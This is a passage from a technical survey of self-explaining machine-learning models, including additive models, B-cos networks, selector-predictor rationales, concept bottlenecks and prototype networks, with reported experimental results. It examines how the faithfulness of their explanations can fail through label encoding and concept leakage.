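Additive models cannot represent the product *x*₁*x*₂. Their predictions for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same total as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but the products total 1 for the first pair of points and 0 for the second. One remedy is to add a term for each important pair of features, and readers can view each term as a contour map. In *Neural Additive Experts*, Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026) compare the options on Californian house prices and other datasets.

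| Model | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.735 |
| Neural additive model | 0.572 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.501 |
| Neural additive model with pairs | 0.492 |
| Neural additive experts | 0.451 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.443 |

Leaving out interactions lowers performance more on some datasets than on others. For predicting deaths in intensive care, the purely additive network had an AUC of 83.4, only one point below XGBoost's.

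Xiong and colleagues propose neural additive experts, a model with several small networks for each feature. A gate that receives all the features controls how the networks' outputs are mixed. Each feature's contribution must lie between the smallest and largest outputs of its networks. A penalty on the differences between the small networks lets the user choose how close the model stays to a purely additive one.

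The gate makes the model more accurate but brings back the ambiguity of SENN. Xiong and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any model with pairs, and in the proof they represent a product by assigning all of it to one of the two features. For *x*₁*x*₂ at (1, 2), this construction can give *x*₁ a contribution of 2 and *x*₂ a contribution of 0, as the weights (2, 0) did.

Even an exact graph can be too complicated to understand. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that current models that include pairs of features have contour maps too irregular for experts to check against what they know. His model uses only 15 maps, each with a single smooth hill or valley. On a bicycle rental dataset, where interactions between features seem to be strong, its error was 66.0. A leading additive model built from decision trees had an error of 99.8 without pairs and 49.4 with them. On house prices,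 Koike's model did worse than the additive model without pairs (0.589 against 0.550).

### B-cos networks

Additive models suit tables, but the meaning of a pixel depends on the pixels around it. B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) introduced in *B-cos Networks*, allow unlimited interactions and still express each output as a weighted sum of the pixels. They do this by changing the basic unit of the network. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, which is the same as computing

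‖*w*‖ × ‖*x*‖ × cos(*x*, *w*),

where ‖*w*‖ and ‖*x*‖ are the lengths of the weight and input vectors and the cosine measures how closely their directions match. A B-cos unit fixes the length of *w* at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power *B*, keeping its sign:

‖*x*‖ × |cos(*x*, *w*)|ᴮ × sign of cos(*x*, *w*).

If the input and weight vectors are at 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5. An ordinary unit with weights of length 1 produces half its maximum output, and a B-cos unit with *B* = 2 produces a quarter. The B-cos unit therefore produces a large output only when its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input.

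The unit's output also equals the ordinary weighted sum multiplied by |cos(*x*, *w*)|ᴮ⁻¹. For a given input, this factor is a fixed number, so each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights. Multiplying the tables for all the layers gives a single table *W*(*x*), and the network's output is *W*(*x*)*x*. Each pixel's contribution to a class's score is its value times its weight for that class, and the contributions add up exactly to the score.

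Many ordinary networks are almost as easy to rewrite. A ReLU network, whose units replace negative values with zero, computes *W*(*x*)*x* + *b*(*x*) for each input. The weights *W*(*x*) do not account for *b*(*x*), which comes from constants inside the network called biases and plays the same role as the offset of −2 in the two-variable example. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) explain that they leave out biases so that the weights account for the whole output.

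A ReLU network without biases also gives a complete account of its output. Its weights equal its gradient except at the kinks, so its SENN penalty is zero almost everywhere. But people generally find these weights hard to interpret, so a low gradient penalty is not enough to make an explanation readable. B-cos networks also push the weights to resemble the input patterns that distinguish each class. When Böhle and colleagues displayed these weights as images, the images looked like the objects in the photographs.

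The contributions add up exactly to the output, but they don't show how the network arrived at the weights *W*(*x*), which depend on the whole input, or what would happen if the input changed. For example, a single B-cos unit with *B* = 2, fixed weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4) outputs 9/5 = 1.8, and the explanation assigns 1.8 to the first input and nothing to the second. But if the second input rises from 4 to 5, the output falls to 1.54, because the input now points further away from (1, 0). *SIC* (2025) uses B-cos explanations in its image classifier and argues that they are faithful by treating *W*(*x*) as fixed for the input in question, although it varies between inputs.

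### Accuracy and evidence for B-cos explanations

B-cos networks lose little accuracy on photographs. In 2022, Böhle and colleagues converted four common networks to B-cos networks and tested them on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One improved by 0.6 percentage points, and the others lost between 1.1 and 1.9. Longer training eliminated the loss for one of those three. The extra calculations made training and prediction up to 60% slower. The 2023 version also works with transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and the strongest networks exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

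Böhle and colleagues tested the explanations by arranging nine photographs of different classes in a grid and generating an explanation for each class. They then measured how much of the positive contribution fell on the right photograph. The B-cos contributions scored close to perfect, and higher than every post-hoc method tested on the same networks, including LIME. The test shows that the explanations highlight the right region of the grid, but not that they highlight the right details within a photograph.

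Later work extends the method to other kinds of network. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts language models that have already had general training. This takes much less computation than training B-cos versions from scratch. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) applies the method to graph neural networks, which work on linked items such as the atoms of a molecule. One test uses artificial molecules whose class depends on two halogen atoms and their positions on a ring of six carbon atoms, so the explanation should pick out these eight atoms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the B-cos explanations scored 0.96, against 0.83 for the better of two post-hoc methods and 0.48 for another self-explaining network.

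Groß and colleagues note that such scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. They consider their explanations faithful by construction, since the contributions add up exactly to the prediction. The limit from the single-unit example applies here too, because each atom's weight depends on the rest of the molecule. Accuracy also fell more than it did for photographs. On two sets of real molecules, the F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73, although on a version of the handwritten digits it rose from 0.86 to 0.93.

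## Models that select part of the input and predict from it

In a selector-predictor model, a selector picks a few words or pixels from the input, and a predictor uses only those to make the prediction. The selected part, often called a rationale, is the explanation. Additive and B-cos networks instead use the whole input and calculate how much each part contributed to the prediction.

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design for text with a model that predicts the star ratings in beer reviews. One reviewer gave a beer five stars for its look and described "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The selector should pick that phrase, and the predictor should be able to predict the five stars from it alone. The model has to learn which phrases matter from only the reviews and their ratings.

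### How the two parts learn together

The selector gives each word a probability, and a random draw then decides which words to keep. Let *z*ₜ be 1 if the draw keeps word *t* and 0 if it does not. For a single rating, the cost of a selection *z* is

cost(*z*) = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ *z*ₜ + λ₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|.

The first term penalizes wrong predictions from the selected words. The second penalizes every selected word, and the third penalizes each start or stop of the selection, which favours phrases over scattered words. In one of Lei and colleagues' settings, λ₁ was 0.0003 and λ₂ was 0.0006. For the six-word phrase about the beer's colour, the second and third terms then add up to 6 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.003. For six scattered words, the selection would start and stop six times, and the two terms would add up to 0.009, which is about the average squared error of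 a predictor that reads the full text.

Training aims for the lowest average cost over all the selections that the selector might draw. Neural networks usually learn from the gradient of the cost with respect to their parameters. But a word is either in or out, so the cost of a given selection does not change smoothly with the selector's parameters. Lei and colleagues therefore draw a few selections and average

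cost(*z*) × ∇ log *p*(*z*),

where ∇ log *p*(*z*) is the change in parameters that would make the drawn selection more likely. Stepping in the opposite direction makes each drawn selection less likely in proportion to its cost, so cheap selections gain at the expense of expensive ones.

These estimates are noisy because they depend on a few random draws. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) trains the model with the Gumbel trick, which replaces each 0 or 1 with a random number between them so that ordinary gradients can pass through the selection. Relaxations like this have not made training reliable. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) trained both kinds of model five times with different random seeds. The F1 score of the 2016 design ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 on sentences from film reviews, and that of a relaxed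 version ranged from 0.19 to 0.80 on news articles.

The original results were encouraging. In 994 test reviews, people had marked which sentences were about the beer's look, smell or palate. The table shows the percentage of each method's selected words that came from the right sentences. Each method selected about 7% to 14% of the text.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
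| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector and predictor | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

Lei and colleagues trained on beer reviews in which the ratings for look, taste and other qualities differed from each other more than usual. A beer that looks good usually gets high marks for everything else, so a model trained on ordinary reviews could predict the rating for look from remarks about taste.

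### The guarantee and its gap

The design is attractive because it guarantees that unselected words cannot affect the predictor. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still describes the design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

Unselected words can still affect the prediction by influencing what the selector picks. In label encoding, the selector passes on the answer through its choice of what to select, not through the content. For example, it could pick commas from positive reviews and full stops from negative ones.

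In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, on images of handwritten digits. They let the selector choose only one pixel from each image, and the predictor still identified the digit 96% of the time. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits, but the selector had classified the image itself and encoded the result in the position of the pixel it chose.

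Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favors this. Suppose that the input fully determines the class, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that every extra feature increases the penalty. Then the best solution selects at most one feature per case, and which feature it selects, if any, encodes the class. The penalty was meant to keep explanations short, but it is lower for such a code than for real evidence. If the labels are noisy, the choice of features can also convey probabilities.

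Label encoding can also leave an important feature out of an explanation whose other features are relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, means that a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to pass on, and pass on nothing else. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether the level was abnormal, so troponin affects every prediction but never appears in an explanation.

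### Green and violet nodes

The problem is easiest to see in graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by edges. Self-explaining versions select part of a graph and classify the whole graph from that part. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) built an artificial task in which each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus exactly one green node and one violet node. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise.

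A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if the graph is positive or the green node if it is negative. The predictor outputs "positive" for violet and "negative" for green. The model is always right, but its explanations are irrelevant because every graph contains both a violet and a green node. If the selector and predictor swapped the two colours, the model would be equally accurate but give the opposite explanations.

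Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a solution can be optimal under three assumptions:

- Every graph has one correct label, with no randomness.
- The selector makes a firm choice about each node, with no intermediate scores.
- There is an "anchor set", which contains one node for each class, and all of these nodes appear in every graph.

For five published designs, a selector and a predictor can then communicate only through the anchor nodes and still reach the lowest possible expected value of the training objective. So the objective does not favor a relevant explanation over an irrelevant one, although the theorem does not imply that training will find the irrelevant one. An extended version of the theorem does not require the same nodes to appear in every graph, because the selector and predictor can communicate through groups of nodes or larger subgraphs instead.

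### Why faithfulness measures miss it

Azzolin and colleagues tested existing measures of faithfulness on models they had trained to give irrelevant explanations. A good measure should have rejected nearly all of these explanations. The table shows the percentage that each measure rejected, as a range over three models. The last row shows their own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST).

| What the measure does | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Film reviews |
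|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Removes the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Removes random edges outside the explanation | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Replaces the rest with part of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

In the coloured-node example, a bad explanation can go undetected. Removing edges changes nothing, because the label depends only on the nodes. Keeping only the green node doesn't reveal the code either. With no red or blue nodes left, blue does not outnumber red, so the selector picks green again and the prediction stays negative.

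EST keeps the explanation and restores different parts of the rest of the graph, looking for the largest change in the prediction. For a graph *G* with explanation *R*,

EST(*R*, *G*) = max *d*(prediction for *G*, prediction for *G*′),

where *G*′ ranges over every part of *G* that contains *R*, and *d* measures the difference between two predictions. Take a graph with five blue nodes and three red ones, in which the model cites the violet node. Without three of the blue nodes, red outnumbers blue and the prediction becomes negative. The violet node was therefore not enough to fix the prediction.

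Trying every part of a large graph is impossible, so EST tried only 50 parts per explanation. This is partly why it missed about half of the bad explanations on two of the tasks. When it tried more parts, its rejection rate rose to about 65%, while the other measures either did not improve or levelled off at about 17%. EST can also reject a good explanation if removing nodes creates a graph unlike those the model was trained on. It cannot detect irrelevant material included with the real evidence, so an explanation that contains the entire input always passes.

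### Irrelevant explanations from ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the models in the usual way, with settings that favoured short explanations. Some of the models learned to use irrelevant nodes without being deliberately trained to do so.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | green and violet nodes |
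| Coloured nodes | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | green and violet nodes |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | background |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | the digit |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | single atoms that say little about the class |
| Film reviews | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | punctuation and common function words |
| Film reviews | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | emotional words |
| Film reviews | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | the whole review |

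On film reviews, the model that highlighted punctuation was about as accurate as the one that highlighted emotional words, so accuracy does not reveal the problem. The same design can behave well on one task and badly on another, as SMGNN did. The strong pressure to keep selections short probably contributed to the problem. DIR keeps a fixed share of each graph, and Azzolin and colleagues cut that share from 60% to 10% for the film reviews, which lowered accuracy by only about two points. They had also added an isolated comma and full stop to every review, which made a code easier to find.

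An earlier study, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023), found that explanations from self-explaining graph networks were unreliable. It compared them with random subgraphs of the same size. One of the models tested, GISST, predicted whether molecules could pass from the blood into the brain. Keeping only its explanation changed whether the prediction was correct more often than keeping a random subgraph did (29% of cases against 21%), although the results varied widely between runs. On an artificial task, keeping the explanation changed this less often than keeping a random subgraph (14% against 32%).

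A selector can give a poor explanation even without a code. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) considers predictors that give the correct label for any graph, including a fragment. Such a predictor would label a lone violet node negative because it contains no blue nodes, so the colour code would fail. If the model is always right and its selector makes firm choices, the training objective then favours the smallest fragment with the same label as the whole graph.

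This works well if the label depends on whether a pattern is present. If molecules with a certain ring are positive, the smallest positive fragment is the ring, and adding more of the molecule cannot change the answer, so the ring is a minimal sufficient explanation. But for the coloured nodes, the smallest positive fragment is one blue node. This fragment has the right label and is relevant to the task, but it doesn't show that the label depends on a comparison with the red nodes.

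### Training the predictor on random subsets

One remedy is to stop the predictor from learning the selector's code. Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which trains the predictor on inputs with each feature removed independently with probability ½. The selector then learns to pick features from which this predictor can give the right answer. Since the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, it cannot learn that a selected pixel in a certain place means "seven".

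EVAL-X, a test based on the same idea, trains a separate evaluator on random subsets of the features and then gives it the selected features. If the selected features contain real evidence, the evaluator should also classify the case correctly. The table shows the results for handwritten digits, where a network given the whole image was 97.8% accurate.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
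|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE (also trained jointly) | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The evaluator did little better than chance with L2X's single pixels. On three artificial datasets with a feature that stood in for troponin, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the jointly trained methods selected it 24% to 62% of the time. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features. On one of these datasets, they made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

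The comparison favours REAL-X because the evaluator trains in the same way as REAL-X's predictor. The evaluator is also less dependable for short selections than Jethani and colleagues suggest. It trains on random subsets of pixels, and for a 784-pixel digit image these contain about 392 pixels and almost never fewer than 340. An image with one visible pixel, or even 20, is unlike anything in its training data.

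An honest predictor does not prevent all leakage either. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define a selector as free of label leakage if

*p*(label | selected values) = *p*(label | selected values, and the selector chose them).

Under their requirement, knowing that the selector chose these features should give no further information about the label or the values of the unselected features. A variation on one of their examples shows how REAL-X can break this rule. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. A predictor that receives neither feature and infers nothing from the selection predicts the average label, 1.

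| Features | What the selector shows | Prediction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | both | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | neither | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | neither | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | both | 2 | 2 |

Every prediction is correct, although the selector shows only half the features on average. It shows none when the default guess is right, so the explanation for those cases is empty. The predictor hasn't learned a code.

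Oosterhuis and colleagues confirmed that this kind of leakage occurs in practice. For a problem with ten yes-or-no features, they calculated the highest accuracy a selector could achieve without leakage for each number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all exceeded this limit.

### Selecting without looking ahead

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of leakage exactly when the probability of choosing a set of features depends only on the values in that set. Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), meets this condition by hiding the input from the selector:

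1. Start with every feature hidden.
2. Decide whether to stop, using only the values revealed so far.
3. If not, choose more features to reveal, again using only those values, and return to step 2. The selector cannot hide a feature again.
4. Predict from the revealed features.

The procedure resembles following a path through a decision tree, where the first test is the same for every input and each later test depends on the results of earlier ones. The order of the choices is part of the explanation. In one image, the model recognized a pair of trousers from two patches of nine pixels each, and no other pixel could have influenced the result.

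The method of Oosterhuis and colleagues has to choose its first feature before seeing any of the input. They show that this is unavoidable if the model may pick only one feature and all combinations of feature values are possible. For example, the method can't begin with the most striking word in a review, because finding that word would require reading the review. It also needs a separate step for each choice, which makes it slow for long inputs. The experiments used only small images and artificial tables.

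On those data, the guarantee did not reduce accuracy compared with other selectors. On an artificial dataset in which one feature determined which others mattered, SUWR had an AUC of 81.0, against 79.2 for the best of the four leaking methods. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage makes selectors more likely to learn chance patterns in the training data. The guarantee covers only which features the model used, and the predictor that combines them is still a black box.

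### Training the two parts separately

FRESH, the method of Jain and colleagues, takes a simpler approach and can handle long texts:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Score each word by the classifier's attention or gradients, and keep the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring passage of a fixed length.
3. Train a new classifier on the extracts alone.

The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because it doesn't make the final prediction. Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with the 2016 design, giving both the same type of language model and the same limits on length. The table shows F1 scores for the best version of each.

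| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | 2016 design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Medical trial results | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH came close to the full-text classifier on four of the five tasks, and its scores varied less between runs. The fixed length is a limitation because some predictions need more evidence than others.

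Separate training also removes the incentive to develop a code, because the first classifier's training doesn't depend on how well the second one predicts. A code could still arise, because the first classifier processes the whole text and its scores may depend on the label it predicts. If its attention happened to be highest on different punctuation in good and bad reviews, the second classifier would learn to use that difference. Jethani and colleagues make the same objection to an evaluation method that retrains a model on selected features. Jain and colleagues concede that FRESH offers no ready explanation of why it selected a particular extract or how the second classifier uses it.

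They also asked people to classify film reviews from the extracts. Readers were right 92% of the time with passages from FRESH and 84% of the time with random passages of the same length. When almost any third of a review reveals the writer's opinion, high accuracy from an extract is weak evidence that the selector found the important part.

### Training a network to name a sufficient subset

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, give up the restriction on what the predictor receives. Their network reads the whole input and produces two outputs, a prediction and a score for each feature. The features with scores of at least 0.5 form the explanation, which should be sufficient to fix the prediction. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the other features altered. The loss is

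*L*(prediction) + λ*L*(faithfulness) + ξ*L*(size).

The first term penalizes wrong predictions, the second penalizes a different prediction on the altered input, and the third penalizes large explanations. The user can replace the other features with a fixed value, draw them at random, or search for small changes that would change the network's prediction.

Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset of a trained network's inputs is NP-hard, even in the simplest of these versions. Their own network produces a subset in a fraction of a second, but without proof that it is smallest or sufficient. They can only measure how often the subset preserves the prediction.

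On a set of film reviews, the explanations contained 29% of the words, and the prediction stayed the same in 98% of cases when the other words were masked. In a harder test, which replaced the other words with random ones, the explanations grew to half the review, and 96% of predictions stayed the same. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both versions. On ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell by 4.7 points, and only 81% of the explanations passed the test, which made small changes to the other pixels.

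That test is less demanding than it sounds, because the rest of the photograph remains visible. If small changes never altered a network's prediction, an explanation with no pixels would pass. The random version is stricter. On handwritten digits, the explanations averaged 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and 99% of predictions stayed the same when random values replaced the rest. Five pixels seem too few to identify a digit so reliably, so the network may have learned a code that links its explanations to its predictions. The test could not detect such a code because it uses the same network.

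For text, even the link between sufficient evidence and correct answers is uncertain. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) examines a score that should be low when a rationale is informative. If the score worked as intended, models would be right more often on texts with low scores. For three language models, this correlation was either absent or reversed.

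## Models that predict through concepts or prototypes

A selector can show which part of an X-ray a prediction depends on, but not what the model detected there. Concept bottleneck models show this as scores for named quantities that doctors themselves use, and prototype networks show it with pictures from the training data.

### How a concept bottleneck works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on the task of grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had also graded ten features of each knee, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. One network, *g*, converts the image *x* into ten scores, and a smaller network, *f*, converts the scores into a grade. The prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)), and *f* never receives the image.

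A simplified model with two concepts shows how a user can correct a prediction. Suppose that

grade = 0.8 × joint narrowing + 0.6 × bone spurs.

The model scores narrowing at 1 and bone spurs at 2, so it predicts a grade of 2. A radiologist notices that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, which lowers the predicted grade to 0.8. She now also knows that the model would have predicted milder arthritis without the supposed spur, but not what would help the patient. If swelling usually accompanies arthritis, correcting a wrong swelling score can make the predicted grade more accurate, but reducing the swelling itself might do nothing for the arthritis.

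Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two networks. Let *c* be the true concept values and *y* the true label, and let *L*_C and *L*_Y measure the errors in predicting *c* and *y*.

- Independent training fits *g* by minimizing *L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*) and fits *f* to the true concept values by minimizing *L*_Y(*f*(*c*), *y*).
- Sequential training fits *g* in the same way, then fits *f* to the scores that *g* produces by minimizing *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*).
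- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ*L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*). A small λ favours accurate labels over accurate concepts.

They also trained models to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The table shows their results from 2020, with errors given as root mean square error for knees and as the percentage of wrong answers for birds.

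| Training | Knees: grade | Knees: concepts | Birds: species | Birds: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues trained linear models afterwards to estimate the concepts from its internal values. These estimates were much less accurate than the bottleneck's scores. The bottleneck did not increase the error on the knee X-rays, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of them to match the ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck models' error rates were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's.

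Concept models made fewer errors than an ordinary network when the backgrounds of the bird photographs changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network was wrong 62.7% of the time and the joint concept model 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training.

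To simulate a radiologist correcting the model, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its *f* had learned from true values. But corrections made the grades slightly less accurate in a joint model with a λ of 0.01, because its scores no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after.

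### How a score can carry more than its name

In an invented example, a model must predict whether knee arthritis is severe from only one concept, bone spurs. Arthritis is severe exactly when the joint is narrow, and the four combinations of spurs and narrowing, each present or absent, are equally common.

| Bone spur | Joint | Bone spur score | Arthritis |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | narrow | 0.97 | severe |
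| yes | normal | 0.83 | mild |
| no | narrow | 0.17 | severe |
| no | normal | 0.03 | mild |

Rounding the score always correctly shows whether there is a spur. The presence of a spur doesn't help predict severity, so a predictor given only the rounded score would be right half the time. But a predictor given the exact scores can learn that 0.97 and 0.17 mean severe while 0.83 and 0.03 mean mild, and it will always be right.

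A doctor would read 0.83 as "probably a bone spur", but the predictor uses it as a sign of a normal joint. If the doctor confirms the spur by raising the score to 1, which is closer to 0.97, the prediction may change to severe.

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's score contains information beyond what the concept's name describes. It resembles the label encoding that selectors can learn. Madsen and colleagues point out in their work on Steerling-8B that an explanation with leakage can still be right about cause and effect. If a score named "sports" also encodes gender, the explanation may correctly state how much the score contributed to the output, but the name describes only part of what contributed.

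*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing how much information the learned score and the true concept each contain about the label. In the example, the true concept contains none, and the score contains the full one bit needed to determine the label. The same comparison between concepts shows whether the score for one contains information about another.

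### Experiments that found leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained knee models with only one concept each. Predictors given the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. The best joint model matched the ordinary network of Koh and colleagues, although it predicted from a single score. The errors of independent models were within 0.06 of those of the predictors given true values, because their *f* could not learn a code.

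Sequential models did slightly better than the true values on nine of the ten concepts and equally well on the other. Margeloiu and colleagues treat these results as similar, but the small advantage may have come from leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage can occur even when *g* is trained on the concepts without any information about the task.

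In one experiment, the task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". The data contained no fours or fives, so the correct score for both concepts was zero for every image, and the concepts could not help. A sequentially trained model was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first network's scores varied slightly with the shape of the digit, and the second network learned to use that variation.

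An incomplete set of concepts makes the problem worse. In another test, a label was positive if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had scores for only two of them. Those two determine the label only when they agree, which is half the time, so predicting from their true values alone gives at most 75% accuracy. Jointly trained models exceeded 90%, because the two scores also carried information about the missing concept.

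Leakage can also mislead a reader about which concepts matter. Mahinpei and colleagues found that one concept seemed more important in the learned model than it was in the rule that generated the labels.

It is harder to tell whether a concept score depends on the right part of an image. Margeloiu and colleagues used post-hoc methods to highlight the pixels behind the bird attributes, and the highlights for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. They acknowledge that the highlighting methods may be at fault. The labels may also be at fault, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. A crow counted as black-winged even in a photograph that hid its wings. A network can learn such labels by recognizing the species first.

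### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before the prediction. In the bone spur example, 0.97 and 0.83 both become 1, and accuracy falls to 50%, as it should. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) observed the same effect on artificial datasets with uninformative concepts, where unrounded scores gave high accuracy and rounded ones lowered it to about 50%.

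Rounding also discards legitimate information about uncertainty, since a score of 0.83 may just mean that the X-ray is unclear. The 2022 method therefore runs *g* many times with random parts switched off and averages the rounded answers. This improved performance on tasks where uncertainty about the concepts mattered, and accuracy stayed near chance where the concepts were uninformative. Leakage returned when the unrounded scores were averaged instead.

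*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats hard concepts as free of leakage by definition, provided that *g* learns them separately from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues, who are less confident about hard concepts, created 100 meaningless yes-or-no concepts by dividing the space of digit images at random. The true (hard) values of these concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78.3% accuracy, and soft scores reached 92.4%. The hard values contained nothing beyond the concepts' definitions, so they did not leak in the strict sense. But enough trivial facts about an image can identify it, so good predictions from many hard concepts do not show that the concepts are relevant.

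Another remedy is a side channel, an extra path from the image to the prediction that bypasses the named concepts. It can preserve accuracy when the concepts are incomplete, but Koh and colleagues warn that it prevents clean corrections. If the side channel also carries information about the bone spur, that information can still affect the prediction after the spur's score is set to zero. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a side channel, in the form of an unnamed score, to the model with a missing concept, the new score did not reliably capture that concept, and the named scores still leaked.

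*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a component that predicts each internal score from the concept's value, to keep the score from carrying any other information. In the example, the best guess for a knee with a spur is 0.90, which is wrong by 0.07 whether the actual score is 0.97 or 0.83. Reducing this error means bringing the two scores together, which removes the hidden information about the joint.

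Leakage can also help developers find missing concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest asking experts to revise the set of concepts if soft scores predict much better than hard ones. In the example, adding "joint narrowing" would make the model accurate without a code. The ten knee concepts were already nearly sufficient, since Margeloiu and colleagues obtained an error of only 0.16 when they used the true values of all ten.

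### Prototype networks

Concept bottlenecks need people to label the concepts, but prototype networks need only the class of each training image. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which identifies a bird by comparing its parts with learned examples. A standard image network first turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. The model has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and each prototype is a list of the same length.

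For a patch at distance *d* from a prototype, the similarity is

log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The model keeps the highest score that each prototype achieves anywhere in the photograph.

The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.5 to a prototype of that species' head, and its wing had a similarity of 4.4 to a wing prototype. With weights of 1, the two prototypes add 10.9 to the score for red-bellied woodpecker. A user can see the matching parts side by side and check the sum.

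Training has three stages:

1. The network learns its features and prototypes together. Besides accuracy, the objective rewards images for having a patch close to a prototype of their own species and for keeping their patches away from the prototypes of other species.
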